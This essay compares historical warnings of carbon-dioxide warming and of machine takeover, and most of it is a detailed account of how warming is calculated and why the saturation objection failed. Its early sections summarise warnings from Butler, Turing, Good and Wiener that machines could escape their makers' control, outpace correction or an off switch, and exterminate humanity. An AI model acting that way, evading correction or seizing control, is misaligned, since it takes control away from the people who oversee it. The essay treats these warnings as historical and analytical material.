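# Calculated Warming and Imagined Machines: How Far Evidence Explains Why One Long-Range Warning Was Believed and the Other Was Not

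## The two warnings and the explanation to be tested

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, and carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat from the Earth to space. Scientists have known since the mid-nineteenth century that the gas absorbs heat, and since 1896 some have tried to calculate how much adding more of it would warm the planet. Over the same period a smaller and more mixed group, among them a satirist and several mathematicians, argued that machines would one day outthink people and take control of human affairs from them (machine takeover).

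Each of these became a long-range warning, meaning a claim that something people are doing or building will cause serious harm decades or more ahead, but the two fared very differently. In 2001 the world's climate scientists announced that they had unequivocally detected global warming, as the American Institute of Physics recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). People warning of machine takeover that year had no comparable statement to point to. The obvious explanation is that physics supported the first warning, while the second rested only on imagination. That may be right, but it needs testing because the warnings also came from different people, had different backers, and reminded the public of different stories.

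### Eight dates

- 1859: John Tyndall, a physicist looking for the cause of the ice ages, showed in the laboratory that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb heat radiation.
- 1863: The English writer Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, wrote that people were creating their own successors.
- 1896: The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground*, made the first calculation of how far carbon dioxide warms the Earth.
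- 1938: The English steam engineer Guy Stewart Callendar, in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, argued that fuel burning was already warming the world.
- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.
- 1956: The physicist Gilbert Plass, in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, used an electronic computer to redo the warming calculation.
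- 1959: The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, described machines designing ever better machines, a process he later named the intelligence explosion.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, told readers of the journal Science that machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

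Some of the people on this list predicted warming without warning of harm. Arrhenius thought that at the coal consumption of the 1890s a doubling of carbon dioxide would take some three thousand years, and in Sweden a few degrees of warming did not sound like a bad idea. According to the American Institute of Physics, Walter Nernst, another eminent scientist of the time, even fantasised about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate. Archer and Pierrehumbert, in *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary on the 1938 paper, remark that Callendar was astonished that people could change the air at all, but that he too thought a little warming would be acceptable.

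Butler's letter is harder to interpret. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly". A page later he demanded "war to the death" against every kind of machine. He signed the letter with a pseudonym, Cellarius, and it is unclear how much of it he meant.

Warnings in the full sense came later, at nearly the same time for warming and for machines. Scientists began to regard warming as a serious possibility and a potential danger only in the late 1950s, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997). Wiener had begun to warn about machines in the late 1940s and was still doing so in 1960, which makes 1960 a fair date for comparing the two warnings.

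### What each warning contained in 1960

A complete long-range warning has five parts: a cause, a mechanism that leads from the cause to the effect, the size of the effect, a date, and the harm that will follow. The table shows how much of this the people who gave the two warnings could supply around 1960.

| Part | Warming from carbon dioxide | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Burning of fossil fuels, about 6 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year | Machines able to outthink people; only simple learning programs existed |
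| Mechanism | Absorption of heat radiation, calculated from laboratory measurements | Machines too fast to correct, too literal in pursuing a goal, or able to design better machines; described in words |
| Size | 3.6 °C for a doubling of the gas; 1.1 °C a century at the 1950s rate of burning | None |
| Date | A test by 2000; a serious problem within several centuries | None |
| Harm | "A serious problem to future generations", with little detail | Dominance of machines over people, possibly human extermination |

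The warming column comes from Plass, who published the figures in 1956 in both a technical journal and a magazine article for general readers. American Scientist reprinted the magazine article as *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010). The takeover column comes from Wiener and Good.

The columns differ most in the row for size. Warming had a calculable mechanism, meaning a causal process whose laws and input quantities people know well enough to compute how large its effect will be. They could still compute it badly. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, Arrhenius had found about 6 °C, Callendar 2 °C and Plass 3.6 °C. Callendar put the current rate of warming at 0.003 °C a year, and Plass put it at nearly four times that. But these were rival answers to the same question, and a later worker could find out why they differed. Plass even told readers how to correct his results. One number in his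 calculation, the extra heat that the Earth's surface sheds for each degree of warming, was uncertain, and he advised anyone who obtained a better value to multiply all his temperatures by the ratio of the old figure to the new.

Nobody could have corrected Wiener in that way, because he had no quantity, such as a speed or a degree of skill, at which control would fail. He did have a real example, a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. From this he reasoned that machines can escape the effective control of their makers. He also argued that an off switch might not be enough, because people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has done it.

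Good's warning, however, was more explicit than Plass's about harm. Plass noted that a rise of perhaps 4 °C would bring a tropical climate to most of the Earth's surface, but he did not say who would suffer or estimate the damage. Good wrote that the outcome would be either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Both warnings eventually had a date by which they could be checked. Plass proposed that the temperature record at the end of the century would help decide between two theories of climate. The theory that the sun's varying output controls the climate implied some decades of cooling, while the carbon dioxide theory implied continued warming. Wiener mentioned that some of his friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself. Five years later, in *Speculations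 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By the end of the century, the deadline Plass and Good had both chosen, the climate had warmed but no one had built an ultraintelligent machine.

### Mechanism, existing cause and observed effect

People who say that there was evidence for warming and none for takeover may mean by "evidence" that scientists knew a mechanism, that the cause already existed, or that someone had observed the effect. For carbon dioxide, these three conditions were met many years apart.

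The mechanism has been known since Tyndall's experiments of 1859. In a passage of 1861 that Plass quotes, Tyndall called the absorbing gases "true causes, the extent alone of the operation remaining doubtful". The cause, meaning chimneys and engines, was visible to everybody. Callendar estimated that fuel burning had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that three quarters of it had stayed there. But it remained uncertain whether the gas was building up, and as late as 1956 Plass conceded that there were too few measurements to prove it. The American chemist Charles David Keeling supplied the proof in 1960, from two years of readings in Antarctica. It took another 41 years, until 2001, for scientists to agree that they had detected the effect, a warming that natural variation could not explain.

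Callendar believed in 1938 that he had all three, because thermometers around the world showed a rise. He was wrong about the last, since later work attributed most of the warming up to 1940, though real, to natural causes rather than carbon dioxide.

In 1960, no one had observed any effect of machine takeover, and its cause was a hypothetical artifact, a machine that did not yet exist. The warning also lacked a calculable mechanism, which is a separate shortcoming, though the two are easy to confuse. Engineers can calculate the load that will break a bridge nobody has built, because they know the laws and the materials, while something that already exists can behave in ways no one can compute. Because the takeover warning had both shortcomings, it is difficult to say which of them kept people from believing it.

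### Belief, warrant and action

A warning's credibility is how far people believe it, and its warrant is how far it deserves belief on the evidence available at the time. The two can differ. Three years before Tyndall, the American painter and amateur scientist Eunice Newton Foote filled a glass tube with carbon dioxide, set it in the sun, and found that the gas took up heat. She speculated that an atmosphere with more of it would have made the planet warmer. Scientists ignored her experiment, whatever its warrant. Warrant is also different from being right, since a careful inference can turn out false and a guess can turn out true by luck.

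Credibility also depends on the audience, since specialists, journalists and governments may believe different things at the same time. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener's speech made headlines and the press treated him as a better-educated Butler. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people "pooh-poohed" the danger.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In 1972 the meteorologist J. S. Sawyer correctly predicted in the journal Nature that the world would warm by 0.6 °C by 2000, but in the same article he saw "no immediate cause for alarm" and asked for more study. Others have believed in the warming but thought the remedy too expensive. Laws, treaties and spending on each danger are therefore poor evidence of how far people believed in it.

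### The evidential explanation and its rival

The evidential explanation is the view that people believed the two warnings unequally because the evidence for them was unequal. As an argument it runs:

1. The warning about warming rested on a calculable mechanism.
2. The warning about machine takeover concerned a hypothetical artifact and had no such mechanism.
3. People believed the warning about warming more than the warning about takeover.
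4. The difference in evidence, and not social causes, accounts for the difference in belief.

Premise 3 needs to specify a time period. Before the 1950s there was little difference in belief to explain, because most experts dismissed carbon dioxide warming too. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's standard compendium recorded that the idea "was never widely accepted". The gap opened slowly after that. In 1970 a leading climatologist, Helmut Landsberg, still thought that the worst case was 2 °C of warming in 400 years.

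The explanation depends most on premise 4. A reader can accept the earlier premises and still doubt this one, because two warnings may differ in both evidence and credibility without the first difference having caused the second. Some writers who rank the dangers facing humanity argue openly from the contrast in evidence. They point out that climate forecasts rest on a causal relation scientists can observe, and that later measurements have mostly matched the forecasts. They add that AI researchers up to the 1990s had promised far more than they delivered, and that forecasts of AI takeover rested on no comparable body of data. They conclude that the takeover forecasts deserve less trust. That conclusion concerns what people had reason to believe. To establish premise 4, a historian would also have to show that the people who believed or disbelieved the warnings were responding to the evidence.

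The social explanation is that people's belief in each warning depended on status, money, interests, institutions and cultural associations. On this view, warming became credible once well-funded scientists at established institutions took it up, while machine takeover sounded like a fable and the companies and researchers building computers had reasons to play it down. If the two warnings had swapped backers and associations, people might have believed the one about machines and not the one about warming.

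A single episode often fits both accounts. Arthur Samuel, an expert at IBM, answered Wiener that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. As a description of computers at the time, this was an evidential reason, but it came from an employee of a company that sold them. In the carbon dioxide case, Plass relied on precise measurements of heat absorption that existed largely because the American military paid for such research during the Cold War, so a social cause produced the data. Such cases are best classified by what changed people's minds. If the measurements persuaded them, the change counts as evidential, whoever paid for the instruments.

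The timing of changes in belief tests the explanation better than single episodes do. If evidence determined belief, belief in warming should have stayed low while the physics was unsettled and risen as the calculations and measurements improved, and belief in machine takeover should have risen when capable machines appeared. If social causes determined it, belief should have changed with the speakers' standing and the listeners' interests, even in years when the evidence did not change.

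## How warming is calculated from the properties of carbon dioxide

Scientists calculate the warming from added carbon dioxide using two numbers. The first is the radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that the added gas causes, in watts per square metre. The second is the extra heat the Earth sends to space for each degree its surface warms. Dividing the first by the second gives the eventual rise in average surface temperature, which is called the climate sensitivity when the amount of carbon dioxide doubles. Arrhenius and Plass did not use the terms "radiative forcing" or "climate sensitivity", but both had to work out how much heat the gas holds back and how far the ground must warm in response.

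### Measuring what the gas absorbs

In 1856, Eunice Foote compared how hot different gases became in sunlight. Her paper, *Circumstances affecting the heat of the sun's rays*, reports 125 degrees Fahrenheit for carbon dioxide, 108 for oxygen, 106 for ordinary air and 104 for hydrogen. Ortiz and Jackson (2020), in *Understanding Eunice Foote's 1856 Experiments*, trace her question to a dispute among readers of Scientific American about why valleys are warmer than mountain tops. They also note that the glass in her apparatus let sunlight in but blocked long-wave infrared, the invisible heat radiation that the ground gives off and that matters for the climate. Foote had therefore measured how gases warm up inside an actual greenhouse, not how much of the Earth's own radiation they stop, and she did not propose a mechanism.

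*The Bakerian Lecture* (1861) describes the apparatus Tyndall used to measure how much heat a gas absorbs. He placed a copper cube of boiling water with a blackened face at one end of a four-foot brass tube. At the other end he placed a thermopile, a device that produces an electric current when one of its faces is hotter than the other. He knew that a glass plate a tenth of an inch thick stopped all the rays from a source as hot as boiling water, so he closed the ends of the tube with plates of rock salt, which lets heat radiation through. A second hot cube warmed the far face of the thermopile, and Tyndall adjusted a screen in front of that cube until the two sources balanced and the needle of his current meter stood at zero. Then he let in the gas. If the gas absorbed heat, the needle moved by an amount he could convert into a percentage.

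Tyndall began measuring how gases absorb heat in the spring of 1859. He tested nine gases and twenty vapours that summer, though he later replaced the results with more exact ones. Oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen and purified air each moved the needle of his instrument by about one degree, when the total heat passing through the tube amounted to 308 such units, so each absorbed about a third of one per cent of the heat. Mixing a little ozone with the oxygen raised the reading to four degrees. According to the American Institute of Physics, water vapour had the strongest effect in the atmosphere, but carbon dioxide also absorbed well, although it makes up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air. The gases that form nearly all of the atmosphere therefore let the Earth's heat pass, while a few trace gases absorb it.

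### Arrhenius's calculation of 1896

Nobody could apply Tyndall's percentages directly to the Earth, because his source was at 100 °C, while the Earth's surface averages about 15 °C and radiates at longer wavelengths. Arrhenius wrote that the right experiment, with a source at 15 °C and as much gas as the atmosphere holds, would need apparatus too expensive for him. He instead used measurements of the heat arriving from the full moon, which the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made between 1885 and 1887.

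Moonlight suited the purpose because its heat had already crossed the atmosphere. When the moon is low, its rays take a longer path through the air and meet more carbon dioxide. On a humid night they also meet more water vapour. Langley had used a prism to split the radiation into 21 groups of rays, so Arrhenius could estimate how strongly each gas absorbed each group by comparing measurements from different nights. For one group, the carbon dioxide in a vertical column of air let 93 per cent of the heat through, and the water vapour in a column of average humidity let 78 per cent through.

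Langley's data were poor. His readings changed from one season to another for no clear reason, and Arrhenius multiplied those from one period by 2.31 to make them comparable with the rest. Of Arrhenius's 42 absorption figures, three implied that a gas strengthened the ray passing through it. He called this "a physical absurdity", set those three to zero, and argued that worthless data would have produced many more such figures. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, has no doubt that the project would have failed without Langley's measurements.

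Next, Arrhenius needed a rule connecting absorption with temperature. He treated the air as a single layer that absorbs a fraction β of the heat radiation from the ground. The layer must lose as much heat as it gains, and so must the ground. He wrote one equation for each and combined them to eliminate the temperature of the air. For ground that reflects no light, the result simplifies to

T⁴ = S / (2 − β)

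where T is the ground's temperature above absolute zero and S depends only on the sunlight. If the ground is at 273 degrees above absolute zero, the freezing point of water, and β rises from 0.70 to 0.80, T must rise by a factor of 1.02, which is between 5 and 6 °C. A reader with a table of logarithms could have checked this in a few minutes.

Arrhenius knew that the atmosphere was not a single layer. He estimated that 40 per cent of the ground's radiation was absorbed within the lowest 233 metres, while the air that radiated to space lay around 15,000 metres up and was some 42 °C colder. Correcting for this difference increased the calculated warming over bare land and sea, but once he averaged in the cloudy half of the world, the result was almost the same as without the correction, so he kept the simpler formula.

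Arrhenius also included the water vapour feedback, which Plass would later leave out. A feedback is any change that warming causes and that then adds to the warming or reduces it. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which also absorbs heat. Arrhenius assumed that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, would stay constant. He calculated the warming from carbon dioxide alone, used this assumption to work out how much vapour the warmer air would contain, and then recalculated the absorption and temperature. He usually needed to repeat the calculation only once.

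He did this for bands of latitude ten degrees wide, for four seasons and for five amounts of carbon dioxide, using about 780 humidity measurements from around the world. The work took most of 1895, and Crawford puts the number of separate calculations at between 10,000 and 100,000. The table gives the lowest and highest of his yearly averages, which mostly rise from the equator towards the poles.

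| Carbon dioxide, compared with 1896 | Change in temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.67 times | −3.0 to −3.4 °C |
| 1.5 times | +3.2 to +3.7 °C |
| 2 times | +5.0 to +6.1 °C |
| 2.5 times | +6.4 to +8.0 °C |
| 3 times | +7.3 to +9.3 °C |

Arrhenius noticed in these figures that each time he multiplied the amount of carbon dioxide by the same factor, the temperature rose by about the same amount. Multiplying the gas by 1.5 warmed the ground by about 3.4 °C, and multiplying it by roughly 1.5 again added another 3.4 °C. He offered this as a rule of thumb for the range he had studied and did not explain it.

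Arrhenius's figure for a doubling of carbon dioxide is less certain than the table suggests. Langley's data covered only a limited range of concentrations, so Arrhenius described his results above 1.5 times the existing amount as extrapolated. He also assumed that cloud cover, winds and ocean currents would stay the same. But he needed only a rough answer to explain the ice ages. He found that a temperature 4 to 5 °C lower required carbon dioxide to fall to between 0.55 and 0.62 of its amount at the time, and his geologist colleague Arvid Högbom thought changes of this size had been possible.

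### Plass's calculation of 1956

By the 1950s physicists had much better spectra, or records of how strongly a gas absorbs at each wavelength. These showed that carbon dioxide's absorption near 15 micrometres, where the Earth radiates strongly, consists of thousands of narrow lines. The lines are broader near the ground, where the pressure is higher. A given amount of gas therefore absorbs differently at different heights, so a calculation cannot treat the atmosphere as a single uniform layer.

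Plass dealt with this by calculating layer by layer. Using laboratory measurements from 1952 and a digital computer called MIDAC, he worked out how much radiation travelled up and down at every kilometre from the ground to a height of 75 kilometres, for three amounts of carbon dioxide. He estimated that these flows were accurate to within 4 per cent. He also found that water vapour, which absorbs at some of the same frequencies, would weaken the effect by at most 20 per cent, partly because water vapour thins out quickly with height while carbon dioxide does not. Some carbon dioxide lines he had left out would make up for at least part of that loss.

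The step from heat to temperature was much cruder. Plass assumed that the Earth would lose an additional 2.3 watts per square metre, in modern units, for each degree of warming. He obtained 3.6 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide under a clear sky, and 2.5 °C after allowing for typical cloud cover. He left out any change in water vapour or clouds that the warming might cause.

In a commentary printed alongside Plass's article in American Scientist, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt checked these numbers against later ones. Plass's forcing for a doubling is 8.3 watts per square metre for clear skies and 5.8 with clouds, while the accepted average is about 4. His figure for warming per watt was also somewhat too high for a planet where only the temperature changes. With modern values for both, a doubling without feedbacks warms the surface by about 1.2 °C. Plass's 3.6 °C falls within the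 modern range because his two overestimates made up for the feedbacks he had omitted, which Schmidt calls a coincidence. Schmidt could show this half a century later because Plass had published his inputs separately from his answer.

### Why more gas means less heat escaping

The modern explanation starts with the place from which heat leaves for space. At the frequencies that carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly, radiation from the ground does not travel far. The gas absorbs it, warms the surrounding air, and radiates both upward and downward, and the gas higher up absorbs much of that radiation in turn. Radiation can escape only from a height where little carbon dioxide remains above it. Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024), in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, give the account that climate scientists now use, which runs as follows:

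1. In the lower atmosphere, air gets colder with height, by about 6.5 °C per kilometre.
2. Cold air radiates less than warm air, so radiation that leaves from high up carries away less heat.
3. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which radiation can escape, and the air there is colder.
4. The Earth now sends less heat to space, while the same amount of sunlight arrives. This shortfall is the radiative forcing.
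5. The Earth gains heat and warms up until it loses as much as it receives.

None of these steps requires any of the ground's radiation to get through the lower air. The saturation objection, that carbon dioxide and water vapour already absorb all the heat they can, therefore does not work.

How much the forcing grows as carbon dioxide is added depends on the shape of the gas's absorption band. Absorption is strongest at a frequency of about 20 terahertz, or a wavelength of 15 micrometres, which Plass studied. It weakens on both sides, halving roughly every 0.26 terahertz. In the middle of the band, the air is so opaque that radiation already escapes from the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. The temperature there no longer falls with height, so adding gas makes little difference. Far from the middle, the gas is almost transparent, and adding more also makes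 little difference. Most of the added forcing comes from the two edges of the opaque region.

When the amount of gas doubles, every frequency becomes as opaque as the frequency 0.26 terahertz closer to the middle of the opaque region was before. Each edge of the region therefore moves outward by 0.26 terahertz. Every doubling widens the region by the same amount and so adds about the same forcing, however much gas was there to begin with. This logarithmic relation explains the pattern that Arrhenius saw in his table.

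### A worked example

Computer programs that follow radiation through the atmosphere, using tables of measured absorption, give the forcing from carbon dioxide as

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre, C₀ is the concentration at the start, C is the concentration at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. The estimated accuracy is about 10 per cent. For a doubling, C / C₀ is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.693, so the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 watts per square metre.

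The warming follows from

ΔT = ΔF / λ

where ΔT is the eventual rise in surface temperature and λ is the additional heat, in watts per square metre, that the Earth loses for each degree of warming. A large λ means that the Earth sheds heat easily and warms little. If λ is 1.85, a doubling warms the surface by 3.7 / 1.85, or 2 °C. If λ is 0.74, the result is 5 °C.

Wordsworth and colleagues obtained these two values of λ by dividing 3.7 by temperatures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its sixth assessment report, of 2021, the IPCC put the chance that the climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 5 °C at more than 90 per cent, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The second formula therefore restates the IPCC's range and does not independently support it. The support comes from the observations and climate models that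 the IPCC weighed.

The same formulas apply to the carbon dioxide that people have already added. Over the last 150 years the concentration has risen from about 280 to 415 parts per million, according to Wordsworth and colleagues. The natural logarithm of 415 / 280 is 0.39, which gives a forcing of 2.1 watts per square metre, more than half of what a doubling would cause. With the IPCC's best estimate, this would eventually warm the Earth by 1.7 °C. The temperature rose by only about 1 °C over that period, partly because the formula gives the warming after the oceans have caught up, which takes decades to centuries. Other gases and pollution also affect the temperature, and some particles cool the Earth, so nobody can test the formula simply by comparing it with a thermometer record.

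### Deriving the forcing from the molecule

The figure of 5.35 depends on databases of measured absorption, which contain about 100,000 lines for this part of the spectrum. Wordsworth and colleagues wanted to know whether the forcing could be calculated from the properties of the carbon dioxide molecule, without these databases.

A carbon dioxide molecule has one carbon atom between two oxygen atoms, in a straight line. The bonds behave like springs, so their stiffness and the masses of the atoms determine how fast the molecule vibrates. It bends at 20.0 terahertz, or 20 trillion times a second, and this sets the middle of the absorption band. It can also stretch, with both oxygen atoms moving out and in together, at 40.1 terahertz.

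The stretching frequency is almost exactly twice the bending frequency, apparently by accident, so the two motions exchange energy. This is called Fermi resonance. Wordsworth and colleagues compare it to two similar pendulums hanging from the same string. The pendulums pull on each other, so each swings at a mixture of two frequencies, one slightly above its natural frequency and one slightly below. In carbon dioxide, the resonance splits one energy level into two, about 3.07 terahertz apart, which produces extra absorption bands on either side of the main one. These bands are weaker because only molecules that are already vibrating can absorb in them, and few are at ordinary temperatures. Another pair of bands, weaker still, lies further out.

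Together these bands give the absorption its steadily falling slopes, on which the logarithmic rule depends. The simplified spectrum has only 750 lines, but its slopes are within about 7 per cent of the steepness that other researchers found using the full database. Without the resonance, the band would be much narrower. The resonance accounts for about half of the total forcing, according to numerical work cited by Wordsworth and colleagues.

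The forcing can be calculated from the slopes with simple arithmetic. At frequencies near 20 terahertz, ground at 15 °C emits about 13.7 watts per square metre per terahertz, and the stratosphere, at −56 °C, emits about 4.5. The slopes derived from the molecule imply that doubling carbon dioxide moves each edge of the opaque region outward by about 0.28 terahertz, widening the region by 0.55 terahertz in total. Across that added width, radiation from the cold stratosphere replaces radiation from the warm ground, which reduces the outgoing radiation by 9.2 watts per square metre per terahertz. The resulting forcing is about 5.1 watts per square metre.

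The full computer programs give 3.7, so the derivation is too high by more than a third. Replacing the calculated slopes with those from the database lowers the forcing only to about 4.8, so most of the error comes from the simplified atmosphere rather than the molecule. The derivation leaves out clouds and absorption by other gases, and assumes that the radiation carbon dioxide newly blocks was coming straight from the ground. In the real atmosphere, much of it was coming from cloud tops and moist air, which are colder than the ground, so blocking it traps less heat. The derivation also assumes that the temperature switches suddenly between ground and stratosphere, when the real change is gradual.

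Wordsworth and colleagues also estimated λ, which is needed to convert forcing into warming. Water vapour blocks radiation from the ground over much of the infrared spectrum. Warmer air contains more vapour, so the heat that escapes at those frequencies hardly increases as the Earth warms. Most of the additional heat must leave through a window between about 21 and 36 terahertz, where water vapour absorbs little. This gives a λ of 2.3 watts per square metre per degree. Dividing their forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre by this λ gives a warming of 2.2 °C. That is inside the IPCC's range, but partly because the forcing is too high. With a forcing of 3.7, the warming would be 1.6 °C, which is below the range because the calculation does not include cloud feedback.

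It is debatable how far this counts as a calculation from first principles, because physicists originally worked out the strength of the resonance from the spectrum of carbon dioxide, and the derivation takes the Earth's temperatures as given. The paper describes its reasoning as "mostly" first-principles and says that it adds no truly new information. The derivation matters to the question of warrant because it reaches roughly the right forcing without the absorption databases or the computer programs. Someone who distrusted both would still have to explain why a few properties of the molecule, most of them printed in a 1945 textbook, give nearly the same result.

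The next table sets the three calculations side by side.

| | Arrhenius, 1896 | Plass, 1956 | Wordsworth and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption data | Heat from the moon | Laboratory spectra | Vibrations of the molecule |
| Model of the air | One layer | Layers of 1 km, up to 75 km | Warm ground and cold stratosphere |
| Forcing for a doubling, W/m² | Not given separately | 8.3 clear, 5.8 with clouds | 5.1 |
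| Water vapour feedback | Yes | No | Yes, in simplified form |
| Cloud feedback | No | No | No |
| Warming for a doubling | 5 to 6 °C | 3.6 °C clear, 2.5 °C with clouds | 2.2 °C |

### Forcing, feedbacks and emissions

All three calculations omit the effect of warming on clouds. Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, and which effect is larger depends on their height, thickness and extent. Arrhenius did not know whether anyone had measured how much light a cloud reflects, so he used the figure for freshly fallen snow. Scientists have since measured clouds in great detail, but they cannot derive how the world's clouds will respond to warming from the properties of a molecule. Clouds form through air movements much smaller than a global climate model can represent, so modellers have to approximate them. Scientists currently estimate that changes in clouds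 will add to the warming, which is partly why the IPCC's range reaches 5 °C.

This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about the forcing. An error of 10 per cent in the forcing changes a warming of 3 °C by 0.3 °C, while the IPCC's range for the sensitivity is 3 °C wide. Feedbacks account for more than half of the expected warming, since a doubling would cause only about 1.2 °C without them. The range has been slow to narrow. When Schmidt wrote in 2010, the IPCC gave 2 to 4.5 °C, which is slightly narrower than its 2021 range, although the panel now attaches a higher probability to its range. A sceptic who accepted the physics of carbon dioxide could therefore still doubt, with some reason, that the warming would be large. Expecting no warming at all would be unreasonable, because the feedbacks would have to cancel nearly the whole forcing, and the best-understood of them, water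 vapour, adds to it.

When the warming will come depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how much of it stays in the air, so even a perfect value for the sensitivity would not be enough to predict it. How much stays in the air is a question for natural science, but it was hard to answer. Högbom thought that the oceans would take up five sixths of any added gas, which is roughly true over many thousands of years but far too high for a century. Plass made the opposite mistake, underestimating what the oceans absorb. He also put emissions at 6 billion tons a year when they were nearer 9 billion. The two errors roughly cancelled, and his forecast that carbon dioxide would rise by 30 per cent in a century turned out to be fairly accurate.

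Emissions depend on population, industry and politics, and forecasts of them were poor. Arrhenius first estimated that carbon dioxide would take three thousand years to double, but twelve years later he spoke of warming within a few centuries because coal consumption had grown so much. A well-known estimate from 1924 was that a doubling would take 500 years, even if the oceans absorbed nothing. In the 1950s the American oceanographer Roger Revelle assumed that industry would go on emitting at a constant rate, and calculated that the concentration would level off after a few centuries at no more than 40 per cent above its starting point. It has already risen 48 per cent since pre-industrial times. According to the American Institute of Physics, a doubling is possible as soon as the late twenty-first century.

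Most of these forecasters wrongly assumed that industry would stay near its current size or grow slowly. The Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson did better in 1959, when they assumed exponential growth and predicted that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25 per cent by 2000. Their improvement came from a better guess about the economy, not from the physics of radiation. The predicted timing of warming therefore depended on an estimate of what people would build and how quickly, as did Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. People who believe a forecast of high emissions may also decide to burn less fuel, which would make the forecast wrong, and no measurement of carbon dioxide can remove that difficulty.

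## Why the carbon dioxide calculation was rejected for half a century

Arrhenius published a figure for the warming in 1896, but from about 1900 until the mid-1950s most experts who mentioned it thought he was wrong. Scientists could therefore calculate the warming, at least roughly, for decades before people believed in it. The experts thought that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the radiation it could, that water vapour would absorb the same radiation anyway, and that the oceans would take up whatever gas people added to the air. All these objections were mistaken, but some had better evidence behind them than others. Where the evidence was weak, something else must explain why the objection lasted.

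### Koch's tube

The saturation objection goes back to an experiment in Uppsala, Sweden, by J. Koch, an assistant of the physicist Knut Ångström. Koch filled a 30-centimetre tube with carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure and sent heat radiation from a black body at 100 °C through it. The gas absorbed about 10 per cent of the radiation. Koch then reduced the pressure, and so the amount of gas, by a third, and reported that the absorption changed by at most 0.4 per cent of the total radiation. Ångström concluded in *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure* (1900) that 30 centimetres of the gas had already absorbed nearly everything it could. From the widths of the gas's absorption bands, he estimated that all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could absorb at most 16 per cent of the Earth's radiation. He thought this share would hardly change unless the amount of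 gas fell below a fifth of its level at the time.

Ångström also attacked Arrhenius's data, with good reason. Moonlight is so faint that Langley had needed a wide slit to measure its heat, and the wide slit blurred the spectrum. Arrhenius had then tried to separate the absorption of carbon dioxide from that of water vapour, though the two overlapped in the blurred spectrum. He concluded that carbon dioxide absorbed across most of the infrared, whereas direct measurements had found only three absorption bands. His figures implied that even a very dry atmosphere would hold back about 60 per cent of the Earth's radiation.

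Koch's own measurement was wrong too. In *Part II* of a pair of articles about the saturation objection, the climate physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, writing as raypierre (2007), used modern absorption data to calculate that Koch should have seen absorption change by about 1 per cent. Pierrehumbert thinks a worse mistake was to compare two such similar amounts of gas. A column of air from the ground to space holds as much carbon dioxide as 250 centimetres of the pure gas, and Koch never used more than 30. If he had compared a 10-centimetre tube with a one-metre tube, he would probably have discovered how absorption grows with the amount of gas, even with the instruments of 1900. Modern data show that the atmosphere is saturated only at wavelengths between about 13.5 and 17 micrometres.

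Even a perfect measurement would not have justified Ångström's conclusion. Koch's tube showed how much radiation passes through a body of gas, not the height from which radiation escapes to space. *A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) points out that Tyndall had compared the atmosphere to a dam across a river as early as 1862. Building a dam higher deepens the river even if the dam already stops all the water. The small percentages were also misleading, because the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide is itself only about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

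Ångström came close to seeing the point about height. Near the end of his paper he noted that with less carbon dioxide, a thicker layer of air would be needed to complete the absorption, so the heat would spread a little further through the atmosphere. The American meteorologist W. J. Humphreys wrote in 1920 that doubling the gas would change where in the atmosphere the absorption happened. Neither worked out how this would affect the temperature at the ground.

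Arrhenius (1901), in *Ueber die Wärmeabsorption durch Kohlensäure*, replied in the journal that had printed the attack. He was scathing about Koch's measurement and argued that absorption in the upper air matters, that the air there is too dry for water vapour to count, and that the absorption bands of the two gases do not entirely overlap. He was right about all of this, but according to the American Institute of Physics, other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood the paper. In the same year Very and Abbe (1901), in *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption*, told the American readers of the Monthly Weather Review that Arrhenius's hypothesis "evidently fails". Even the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had built his own theory of the ice ages on carbon dioxide, decided that Ångström had refuted it.

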